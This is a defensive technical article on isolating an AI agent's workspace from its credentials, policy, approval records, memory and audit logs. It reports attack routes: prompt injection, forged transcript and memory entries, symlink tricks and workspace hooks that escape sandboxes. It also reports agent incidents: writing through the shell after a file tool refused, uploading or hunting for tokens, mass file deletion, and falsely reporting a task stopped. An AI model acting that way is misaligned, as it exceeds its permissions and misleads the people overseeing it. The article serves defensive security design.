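# Separating an AI agent's workspace from its credentials, policy and audit records

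## What an agent can write, and what must be kept from it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it read and write files, run commands and call services. Programmers use agents to repair and extend code, and some companies let them send messages, change records or move money. An agent's workspace is the files and directories set aside for it to write in. The agent also relies on data it must not alter, such as the keys that give it access to services, the rules it must follow and the log of what it has done. On a developer's computer, all of this usually sits under one user account, so a program that can write to the workspace can also change the rest. Computer security researchers were working on how to keep such things apart long before language models existed, and their central idea dates from 1972.

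### How text becomes a file write

A language model produces only text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The shell tool, which runs typed commands, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

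An agent edits files and calls outside services through the same loop. A file tool takes a path and the new contents, and a service tool sends a request over the network. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the file tools and the shell can each reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

The operating system determines what a command can do once it runs. Its core, the kernel, controls the disk and the network, so a process (a running program) must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file or start another program. The kernel decides whether to allow the request largely by user account. Each process runs under an account, and each file has permissions that specify which accounts may read, write or run it.

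The harness is an ordinary process. Gyorffy observes in *Your coding agent has your keys* that it inherits the user ID of whoever starts it, and the commands it launches normally inherit that ID too. Nothing in a system call distinguishes a command that a person typed from one that a model generated, so the agent can overwrite any file that the person can.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to running at ring 0, the processor mode reserved for the kernel. The comparison is a little loose, since an ordinary account cannot rewrite the kernel, but a developer's account still holds much that is worth stealing. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens among its usual contents. Li and colleagues also searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms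 from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 present with essentially the same behaviour and 65 missing, most of them protections. The exact counts deserve some caution, because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on documentation and reasoning rather than on a test or a cited measurement. Their explanation for the pattern is still persuasive. Operating-system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile, while agent designers treated the model as a cooperative component.

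Vendors offer ways to give an agent less than the user's full rights. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The file tools follow the harness's own permission rules, and local tool servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools) run with the user's full access. The Codex sandbox likewise applies only to Codex's own shell tool, according to Bolin.

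### Protected state

Protected state is the data that an agent's work depends on but that the agent must not alter. It comes in five kinds.

- Durable agent state is the memory, transcripts, checkpoints and schedules that outlast a session and shape later ones. An agent that can write it freely can leave instructions that a later session loads as if the user had given them.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is calling. An agent that can write them can swap in a key for another account, or one with wider rights.
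- Policy is the set of machine-readable rules that allow an action, refuse it or hold it for a person. An agent that can write the policy can permit itself whatever the policy refused.
- Approval records hold each person's consent to one stated action, together with the consumed receipts, which show that an approval has already served its purpose. An agent that can write these can forge a consent or make a spent one look fresh.
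- Audit records are the log of what the agent did. An agent that can write them can remove the traces of a mistake or a break-in.

Durable state is the difficult item on the list, because an agent must be able to add to its memory for that memory to be useful. The workable rule is that the agent may submit entries, but a separate component decides which ones to store and how to label them. Current products are often less strict. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps both transcripts and Claude's notes to itself in a directory under the user's home, which the user's own account can ordinarily write to.

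### Mistakes, planted text and unrequested goals

An agent can damage protected state without anyone meaning harm, by acting reasonably on a false belief. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch of the code for their own.

In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the outsider's text in one input and has no dependable way to tell instructions from data. Li and colleagues identify prompt injection with the confused deputy, an old problem in which a program holds one person's authority and someone else induces it to use that authority. NVIDIA notes that the planted text can arrive in a code repository,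 in a proposed change to one, or in a tool server's reply.

How often injection succeeds depends heavily on who is attacking. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) compares two results from 2026 for Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported attacks that worked in three or four runs out of five. Rehberger acknowledges that five runs are too few to estimate the rate well, but they are enough to show that it is not zero. A fixed set of scenarios measures resistance to the attacks in the set, but an attacker can look for others.

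The remaining threat is an agent that pursues something its operator did not ask for. The mild form is overeagerness. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, another that tried to change a production database, and a third that began searching for other tokens after a login error. Each was apparently trying to finish its task. In the severe form, the agent has a goal of its own, which is what researchers usually mean by misalignment. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it.

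The differences between these threats matter less in storage design than one would expect. Each threat has to become a tool call and then a system call before it can alter a file on the machine. Refusing the call at that point works whatever the cause, so the operator does not need to diagnose the agent first. A better model does not remove the need for these refusals. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that authority is a property of the deployment, while alignment is a property of the model, and that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority.

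### Trust domains and the reference monitor

The refusal has to come from outside the agent's trust domain. A trust domain is a set of software and storage in which whoever controls one part can get control of the rest. Moving the policy file from the workspace to another directory does not protect it if the agent's account can write to both. Putting the check in the agent's own process is no better because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, the check then fails along with the agent it constrains. A separate domain needs a barrier that the agent's permissions do not let it cross, such as another user account, another kernel or another machine.

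The standard test for such a checker comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences focused on keeping outsiders out. They did nothing to stop what Anderson called the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach other people's data. An agent is in much the same position, because it already has access to the system and can run code.

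Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a checker that compares every access a program attempts with a list of what its user may do. The checker must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because it gives no protection if the program being checked can alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson assessed a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements. GCOS III suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran on a user's behalf, and with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

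Suppose an agent's prompt tells it never to edit files outside the project directory. Nothing invokes this rule when a write occurs, so if the model emits a forbidden tool call anyway, the harness passes it on. The rule can also be tampered with, because it shares the model's input with the text it is supposed to govern, and planted text can countermand it. It can disappear even without an attacker. Claude Code replaces a conversation that grows too long with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may not survive. Finally, nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour no one can fully inspect. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion on all three requirements. They give models trained to rank some instructions above others partial credit for being harder to bypass, and none for the other two requirements.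 NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that attackers routinely subvert prompt-based guardrails.

Such rules are still worth writing, since a model that usually obeys them causes fewer incidents. They just cannot be the barrier.

A check outside the model can also fall short. A check in the file tool does not cover the shell, and a check that is itself a model is hard to verify. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Li and colleagues rate host sandboxes as fully meeting all three requirements, which seems generous because they judge "verifiable" by whether someone can check the *policy* in advance. Anderson required that the whole mechanism be checkable, and a sandbox that relies on a general-purpose kernel depends on far more code than GCOS III ever had.

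### Reading, writing and using

Anderson's list of permissions distinguished reading data, writing it and executing a program. A similar distinction is useful for protected state. An agent may be unable to read, write or use something, and none of these restrictions implies the others.

An agent can leak what it can read and corrupt what it can write to. Anthropic gives the example of a compromised agent that could send out a user's login keys if it had open access to the network, or plant a back door in system files if it had open access to the disk. A less familiar option is to let an agent use a credential without being able to read or copy it. Anthropic explains that in the web version of Claude Code, the agent works with a limited credential that only an intermediary program accepts. The intermediary checks the request, for instance that the agent is uploading code only to the permitted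 branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to the code-hosting service GitHub.

An agent that can neither read nor write a payment key can still empty an account if every payment request it makes goes through. NHI Mgmt Group's *Coding agent sandboxing does not solve authority isolation* argues that containers and virtual machines protect the host but do not limit what an agent does through valid credentials. Policy and approvals must therefore limit how the agent uses them.

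### One refund of $500

Suppose a fault in a company's billing software overcharged a customer by $500. The company assigns an agent to repair the software and lets it issue one $500 refund to that customer after one employee has approved the refund. A broker, a process outside the agent's trust domain, carries out approved requests on the agent's behalf.

| Item | What it holds | What the agent may do |
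|---|---|---|
| Workspace | A copy of the billing code, its tests, scratch files | Read, write and run |
| Durable agent state | Notes and transcript of the repair | Read; submit new entries |
| Payment key | The secret that the payment service accepts | Use through the broker; neither read nor write |
| Policy | Refunds need one approval and may not exceed $500 | Read |
| Approval record | The employee's consent, and whether it is spent | Read; have the broker spend it once |
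| Audit log | Each request, decision and payment | Cause new entries; never change old ones |

All three threats could affect this arrangement. The agent reads a customer's complaint while reproducing the fault, and the complaint might contain an instruction to pay a different account. An overeager agent might try to raise the limit in the policy if it finds that the correct refund is $520.

The least obvious case is an honest mistake. The payment service makes the refund, but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees a timeout and asks again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works through this case with a $500 transfer. A single-use token does not prevent a second payment if the issuer will create another token for the same approval. The issuer needs a lasting record of the approval and how much of it remains. *Permission to Retry* (2026), which uses a single refund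 as its test case, ties an authorization to the party it covers, an exact action, a policy version, an expiry time and a number of permitted effects. For the billing agent that number is one, and the agent must not be able to reset it after the money has gone.

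## Memory, transcripts and checkpoints

Any repair the billing agent makes produces durable state. Each command it runs adds to its transcript, the record of messages, tool calls and results. It also saves notes on the billing code to its memory. If the work stops overnight, the harness restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the session or its files. Later sessions mostly use this material without checking it, so the agent should not be able to rewrite it.

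### How coding agents treat their own records

Li and colleagues looked for 116 operating-system mechanisms in agents and found 11 matched, 65 missing, 26 "degraded" and 14 altered. A degraded mechanism still exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids. The altered mechanisms have changed enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. They judged stored state to be one of the weakest areas. Six of its eight mechanisms are missing, including any review before a note enters memory and any way to roll notes back. The audit log is one of the altered mechanisms. An operating system's kernel writes its log where the programs it monitors cannot reach it, whereas an agent's transcript is stored in files that the agent's own tools can modify.

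Most of these verdicts came from documentation, so Li and colleagues also ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on three terminal agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run started in a fresh container with no internet access, and all three harnesses used the same OpenAI model. In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In real-model runs, usually five per condition, the model chose the tool calls. The researchers judged the outcome from the files and processes left in the container. This mattered because one tool reported a deletion that the harness had refused.

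| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits its own settings file | In bypass mode | In bypass mode | In bypass and edits modes |
| Agent rewrites its own transcript | In bypass mode | In bypass mode | Refused, by a filter with another purpose |
| Forged record loads as a user message on resume | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
| Agent's note loads as instructions in the next session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
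| File tool rejects an edit based on an outdated read | Yes | No | No |

Bypass mode turns off the approval prompts, and edits mode lets the agent change files without asking. The settings result held in all five runs for each condition. It shows that the agent can write to the file, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the harness then adopts the change.

The result on resuming a session is more serious. The researchers added a record that the user had never sent to a saved session, and all three harnesses passed it to the model as the user's own message. Each harness ignored records in the wrong format in six of six runs, so they check a record's format but not its origin. This is worse than ordinary prompt injection, where the hostile text at least arrives as a file or a tool result. Li and colleagues do not count it as an exploit because the forger needs write access to the user's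 files. That is reasonable for an outsider, but the agent itself often has that access.

Notes are almost as easy to misuse. A note in the user-level memory file loads in every project, and its text remains in the transcript even after the file is deleted. Pages that the agent fetched also stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Some gaps did no harm because of how the model behaved. For example, only Claude Code's own writing tool refuses to overwrite a newer edit, but the real model kept the newer edit in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or appending to it.

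The remaining experiments support the wider claim that checks sit in individual tools.

- **Files.** Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the workspace, but in all five real-model runs the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after a refusal.
- **Network.** The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination, while a shell command could reach an internal host under all three harnesses. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent did so in five runs of five, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's never tried.
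- **Sub-agents.** A sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, in 45 of 45 runs. In Codex CLI it could also imitate the label that tells the parent who wrote a report.
- **Stopping a task.** Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running.
- **Time.** A forged date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the clock. They accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs.
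- **Model-based reviewers.** The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action in all ten combinations of reviewer and failure. Both read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write. Nobody tried to talk either into approving something harmful.
- **Process memory.** No harness offered a limit on memory use, and under all three a process could read secrets in another process's environment variables.

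Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 behaved as the documentation suggested, 7 needed a more precise description and 2 moved from missing to degraded. The tests show what a harness permits but provide little evidence of how often an attack would succeed. They cover one model, fixed product versions and runs without a person present. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The scripted results depend less on sampling because the harness responds to the same tool call the same way each time.

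### Session logs outside the sandbox

The direct way to keep an agent from rewriting its transcript is to store the transcript where the agent's code cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account from April 2026, explains how the company came to do this for the agents it hosts. At first, a single container held the harness, the working files and the session record. If the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session was stuck, engineers had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data.

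Anthropic then split the system into a sandbox, a harness and a log. Commands run in the sandbox, which the harness calls from outside like any other tool. The harness writes each event to the log, which is append-only and stored outside both. If a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by its session number and continues from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new sandbox.

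Anthropic presents the log mainly as a way to survive crashes, and its security argument concerns credentials. The arrangement still addresses the problem shown by the transcript results, because code in the sandbox no longer shares a disk with the session record. The record is also separate from what the model currently sees, so if a summary of a long conversation loses something, the original events remain available. Because a container now starts only when a session needs one, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%.

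Other developers describe a similar layout. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping audit logs, human review and recovery state in the harness, outside any one container, and treats combining the two as a convenience for prototypes. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends the separation because developers should assume that someone will attempt prompt injection. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the harness and the code can run on the customer's own machines, so the two parts may belong to different organisations. Mendral, which develops agents, keeps its loop outside the sandbox and replaces a sandbox that fails mid-session.

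This separation stops writes that come from the sandbox, but not writes through a tool that runs on the trusted side. Arcjet's *A sandbox is not a tool policy* describes the general problem in Eve, a framework from the hosting company Vercel. Eve keeps durable state and secrets in the application and gives the agent's shell a separate machine, but the application's own tools still run with full secrets whenever the model calls them. If one of those tools can edit old sessions, the agent can use it to edit them too. Whoever controls the harness can also append false events. Hash chains make later changes to a log detectable, but they do not help against an entry that was false when it was written.

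### Checking a memory before storing it

A complete log works poorly as memory because something still has to select what later sessions will read. The agent can draft memory entries, but a process outside its trust domain should check and commit them. The agent should have read-only access to the stored memory.

Google's *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of Gemini CLI that is off by default, follows most of these steps. A background agent reads past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and drafts changes to the memory files. It cannot edit the active files, so the drafts go to an inbox. The program parses each memory change, confirms that it affects only permitted files, and applies it in one step if the user approves. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* describes a similar flow for a coding agent, in which the user can also edit a draft before saving it. However,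 the main agent in Google's version can still write to the memory files directly, which fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

Anthropic's hosted agents rely more on repairing memory after a bad write. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the operator attaches a memory store to a session as a directory, either read-only or read-write. The filesystem enforces this setting, so the model cannot write to a read-only store. In a read-write store, which is the default, each change creates a version that nobody can alter and that records which session made it. The operator can use these versions to find a bad entry and restore the earlier text, but old versions may disappear after 30 days, and any session that starts before the repair reads the bad entry. A company can limit the damage by giving the agent read-only access to shared reference material and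 its own small read-write store for notes.

OpenAI's defaults for memory are looser than its advice about harnesses. The sandbox memory in its developer kit stores both session files and memory files in the agent's workspace. When a session closes, the software extracts lessons from the session's record for later runs. An agent with a shell could presumably alter either the record or the lessons. Developers can turn off live updates or make memory read-only.

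A gate also has to cover every way into the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four.

- An outside text tells the agent to remember something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful.
- The harness condenses a long conversation into memory.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, a stored procedure for next time.

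A check on the "remember" command alone would miss at least the last two, where no request to remember anything needs to appear.

The gate can limit which parts of an entry the model writes. In *Membrane* (2026), a system that stores lessons from past attacks on agents, the model writes an entry's content, while ordinary code sets the fields that determine the entry's standing and rejects entries that break the required structure. Entries inserted directly into the store bypass this code, so the design still depends on who can write to the disk. The host should also check the store itself to confirm what was saved. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test suite for memory attacks, compares copies of the store from before and after a write, and does not count the agent's own report or a successful tool call as proof. These measures remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found only a handful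 of systems that block an entry until its source and authority justify saving it, and notes that the ones that track origin assume the source information is trustworthy.

### Verifying a checkpoint

A checkpoint can combine material that deserves different levels of trust. OpenAI's developer kit separates a snapshot of the workspace, the details for reconnecting to a sandbox, and the harness's state, which includes the conversation and any approvals. The agent could have written anything in the workspace snapshot, so the host should treat it as untrusted. The host must load the harness's state from storage that the agent cannot write to.

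Li and colleagues list verifying a checkpoint before resuming from it among the things still to be built, though the basic technique is old. When the harness saves a checkpoint, it computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the checkpoint changes, and stores it outside the sandbox. Before loading the checkpoint, the host recomputes the digest and stops if the two differ. The digest has to cover each message's sender as well as its text, because the attack relied on forged records that appeared to come from the user. A digital signature also works, but only if the agent can't access the signing key. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes related recovery tools, including versioned snapshots and logs of every write.

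An outdated checkpoint passes this test because it is genuine. The host therefore also needs its own record of which checkpoint is the latest, or a restore could bring back an approval that has already been used. Even the right checkpoint restores only some of what the agent changed. Claude Code's checkpoints rewind the conversation and the edits made with its file tools, but not changes made through the shell, and no checkpoint can undo a sent email or a payment. Li and colleagues propose a log that records each step before it runs, so that a restarted agent would at least be able to see what it may already have done.

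Permissions should not come from the checkpoint. In a talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Ishaan Sehgal compares an agent's log to a video game's save file, which outlives any one console, and includes permissions among the events the log records. They belong there as history, but a log entry proves only that somebody granted a permission at some point. The employee who approved the billing agent's refund, for example, may have withdrawn consent overnight. The host should check the current policy and approval records before the agent acts.

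The three terminal agents already do part of this, since none of them kept its permission mode after a resume. Li and colleagues had expected from the documentation that the mode would be restored. This helps less if the agent can edit the settings that supply the new mode. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task after the resume, although the task did not run during the 200-second test. A schedule is in effect permission to act later, so the harness should ask the user to confirm it again.

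### Authentic entries that are wrong

Write protection preserves a record whether or not it is true. For example, a customer's complaint might say that refunds should go to a new bank account. The billing agent could submit that as a note, and the host could label its source correctly and store it unaltered. A later session searching for notes about the customer will find this one as readily as any other because, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, retrieval ranks memories by similarity and does not check whether they are trustworthy.

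Filters for accuracy help less than their scores may suggest. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines a store's contamination rate as the share of its entries that are false. It also measures recall, the share of correct candidates that the filter admits, which matters because a filter can keep contamination low by rejecting nearly everything. But an entry counts as correct if it agrees with its source, so a faithful note of a fraudulent complaint would pass.

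An agent's own authentic records can cause the same problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a filter that hides memories after someone has revoked them. On one system, the filter cut unsafe decisions to 0.0%. The researchers then took runs in which an agent had already acted unsafely on a revoked memory, and let that agent record its decision in a journal as usual. Three later agents, working one after another on related tasks with the filter on, made the unsafe choice in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs. The filter removed the revoked memory but left the journal entry, because the entry was current and authentic. These rates apply only after a first unsafe decision, so they don't estimate how often agents make unsafe decisions in general.

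One response is to record what each memory entry came from, so that revoking an entry also flags everything that agents derived from it. The survey of memory security describes a system called MemLineage that signs these records and checks them before a sensitive action. Derivation is hard to trace because a model draws on its whole input at once, and Li and colleagues list reliably linking each action to the input that caused it as an unsolved problem. A simpler safeguard for the billing agent is to have the broker take the bank account from the company's customer records and ignore whatever the agent remembers about it.

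## Limiting writes to the workspace, and files that other programs later run

Keeping transcripts, policy and approval records outside the workspace helps only if the agent can't write there. Without an enforced limit, one mistaken command can affect the whole disk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's report that the agent in the Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project folder while in full-access mode. At least eight other users reported the same behaviour.

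A write boundary is a kernel-enforced limit on which files a process may change. Developers build one with mounts, user accounts or path rules, and often combine them.

### Mounts, accounts and path rules

A mount makes a directory appear at a chosen place in the file tree that a process sees, and it can be read-write or read-only. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes both options for agents that run in a virtual machine on the user's computer. With a direct mount, which is read-write, the agent's edits change the user's own files immediately. In clone mode, the agent sees the user's code through a read-only mount and edits a private copy. The user later fetches the changes and chooses whether to merge them. Even an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine cannot alter the original files, but it can read everything in the mounted directory, including password files that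 the user never put under version control.

With a separate user account, the agent sees the same files as the user but lacks permission to change most of them. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains how the Codex team arrived at this method. The team's first version ran commands under the user's own account, but Windows allowed a write only if both the user and an artificial identity used only by the sandbox had permission. That identity could write to the workspace, except for a few folders that held version-control data and Codex's settings.

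This worked for files but not for the network, because Windows Firewall could not distinguish the agent's commands from the user's other programs. Codex now keeps the double check and runs each command under one of two dedicated accounts, one with network access and one without. Setup therefore needs an administrator. The team had rejected the simpler option of labeling the workspace as low-trust and running Codex as a low-trust process, because every other low-trust program on the machine could then have written to the workspace.

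Path rules let the kernel restrict one process more than others under the same account. Linux offers these through Landlock and macOS through Seatbelt. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that each Landlock rule names a directory tree and the actions a process may perform there. A process can place itself under such rules without administrator rights. Its children inherit the rules, and all of these processes can add rules but not remove them. A harness can therefore restrict a command and everything it starts by applying the rules just before running it. Landlock also blocks a process from moving a file to a directory where the process would have more rights over it.

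Landlock has gaps that a harness must allow for. Its rules do not affect files that a process opened before the rules took effect, so the harness should not pass a command any protected files that are already open. Landlock also cannot yet restrict changes to a file's owner or permissions. A rule on one layer of OverlayFS, a file system that merges several directories into one view, does not restrict the merged view.

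Protecting a file inside a writable directory is harder still. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, notes that Landlock grants access to whole directory trees and cannot exclude files within them that match a pattern. Seatbelt can, because its rules may deny a path that a broader rule allows. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own view of the file tree, as Codex's usual method on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Codex makes its protected folders read-only again when they lie inside a writable one.

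Products also differ in what happens when the boundary is unavailable. OpenAI states that Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy. Anthropic says that Claude Code, by default, runs commands without the sandbox if a user has turned it on but it cannot start. Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. OpenCode, another agent in *Harness Engineering*, has no operating-system sandbox and relies on permission rules and an analysis of each command's text.

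### Why checking commands is not enough

Rules about command text are easy to write, but they miss many of the ways to reach a file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) shows this with a coding agent working on a fluid-flow simulator. Some of the simulator's files contain unpublished research. The compiler must read them to build the program, but the agent must not, because anything the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

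Roy listed fifteen routes by which the files' contents could reach the agent and compared two defences. The harness's permission rules, which match command text and file paths, covered three routes, and its operating-system sandbox covered nine. These counts include two routes that both defences covered, so together they covered ten. Only the permission rules covered the harness's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

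The other five routes went through programs the agent was already allowed to use or trigger: the compiler, a build recipe, the version-control history, a tool server, and a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set point. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, both of which the harness blocked, and inferred the rest from documentation and the known behaviour of the shell. The count therefore describes only what the rules can express in one installation.

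A longer list of forbidden commands did not solve the problem. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586 and from 10 command names to 145. The last revision added no names. It fixed an oversight that had left a protected file open to 15 commands the list already blocked from a protected directory. The rules also interrupted legitimate work. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, the harness rejected a whole line of chained commands because one of them matched a rule.

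Roy studied reading, but writing raises the same difficulty because almost any program can change a file. NVIDIA explains that an application checking tool calls cannot monitor what happens once another program starts. A kernel boundary also covers that program.

Even the kernel boundary could not enforce the rule Roy wanted, because the compiler and the agent ran under the same account and opened the same path. A broker under a second account can approximate the rule by holding the protected files, building the program on request and returning a filtered result. But compiler errors quote the code they refer to, so a filter strict enough to hide protected code also removes feedback the agent needs to correct its work. Protected state is usually easier to handle. Nothing the billing agent compiles or tests needs to open the approval records or the audit log, so the kernel can block every process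 in the agent's trust domain from opening them.

### When a name leads to another file

Most rules refer to a file by its path, but a path is only a name and may lead somewhere unexpected. A symbolic link redirects one path to another. A hard link gives the same file a second name. On a Mac's default file system, names that differ only in capitalization also lead to the same file. Commey argues that in many attacks on coding agents, a check approves a name that a later step resolves to a different object.

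In one case from July 2026, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like an ordinary project file but was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed only the link's name. Even when the path check is correct, a write still goes to the wrong place if another process replaces a directory with a link between the check and the write.

A command allowlist may approve a program because it usually displays information, even though its options also let it write files or start other programs. Git, a version-control tool, reads settings from the repository it is working on, and some of those settings name programs for it to run, so a command whose text looks harmless can still have harmful effects.

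The remedy is to identify the actual file or program before deciding whether to allow access, then confirm at the moment of use that it is still the same one. Seatbelt does the first part for symbolic links by matching the path they lead to. Hard links are more difficult because both names refer directly to the same file. Docker warns that, with a direct mount, an agent can change a file outside the workspace if a workspace file is a hard link to it. Clone mode prevents that write. Anthropic says that if a symbolic link appears where a protected settings file should be, Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the link's target, starting with the next command.

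### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

An agent that writes only to its workspace can still cause a program to run outside it. Development tools look for certain files in a project and act on them, usually with the user's full rights. Docker lists several kinds of these files that users should review after a session.

| File in the workspace | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Editor task | The code editor | When the user opens the project |
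| Version-control hook | Git | When the user commits or pushes code |
| Build file | The build tool | During a build or installation |
| Automated-testing configuration | The code-hosting service | When the user pushes code |
| Agent settings | The harness | At start-up or at set points in a session |

Version-control hooks are particularly easy to miss because Git leaves them out when it displays code changes. Commey cites seven sandbox escapes that the company Pillar Security described in July 2026. In most of them, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote a file in the workspace that a program outside the sandbox later ran.

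NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, says agents should not write outside the workspace and should not write to configuration files anywhere, even inside the workspace. Hooks and the start-up commands of tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape its limits. A harmful hook in a shared repository may also reach colleagues who copy the repository. The red team says users should change agent configuration files by hand, and that an approval prompt is not enough. It also recommends running the editor and everything it starts in a sandbox, to limit the damage if a harmful file runs.

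Claude Code's sandbox follows much of this advice for shell commands. According to Anthropic, it blocks writes to the harness's settings and hooks, editor settings, shell start-up files and Git's hooks. It also blocks files that would make Git wrongly treat the workspace as a repository's internal data. Users cannot exempt individual paths, but they can turn off file isolation altogether. A routine Git merge fails if it needs to replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to run the merge outside the sandbox, without these protections.

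No list of protected files can be complete, because some tools recognise a directory by its contents, whatever its name, and new tools bring new files to protect. More fundamentally, agents need to edit some of the files that people later run. The billing agent's job is to change code and tests, and employees will run both. Docker advises users to treat an agent's changes like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. The company should also run the new tests somewhere without access to the payment key, because a reviewer can miss a harmful line.

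### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Zero-Trust Agent Cells, the system Commey presented in October 2026, tries to close both gaps. The agent and its harness run in a cell, a kernel sandbox that blocks all but a few necessary actions. The agent can load its own software, read its signing key and connect to a broker, but it cannot open workspace files, use the network or start another program. Even file reads go through the broker, so the policy also covers secrets stored among the project's files.

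The broker handles each request in six stages.

1. It checks the signature to establish which agent sent the request, and rejects repeats.
2. It follows any links and identifies the actual file, program or network address.
3. It compares that object with the policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person.
4. If the policy requires approval, it waits for one that covers this exact object and works only once.
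5. It carries out the request.
6. It adds the outcome to a signed log, which already contains a record of the authorization.

Suppose the billing agent asks to write to a notes file that is really a link to the company's refund policy. The broker finds that the target lies outside the workspace and refuses. If the link appears only after this check, the write still doesn't reach the policy, because the broker opens a file by following its path one directory at a time and stops at any link. On reads, it also compares the file's identity number with that of the file it approved.

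The broker cannot monitor what happens inside a program such as Python, so it runs each program in a second sandbox. It generates that sandbox's Seatbelt rules from the same policy. Where the broker would require a person's approval, the sandbox denies the operation, because a running program has no way to request approval. Programs also cannot start other programs, which prevents them from leaving a background process that swaps files during a later request.

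The default policy has 26 path rules. The agent needs approval to access likely credentials or to write files that other tools run or take instructions from. The policy forbids direct writes to Git's internal data. If a tool recognises a directory by a file inside it, the rules protect that file, so renaming the directory does not bypass them.

#### Containment

Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. An attack counted as successful only if the intended harm appeared in the files, service logs or repository, or when a developer's tool ran afterwards. Each attack ran against several configurations, including an allowlist of tools, commands and network hosts, and a command sandbox similar to those in current products. The sandbox let programs read anything, but they could write only to the workspace and a temporary directory.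 It did not confine the agent's own process.

The table gives the number of successful attacks. "Held" means that the request was still waiting for a reviewer.

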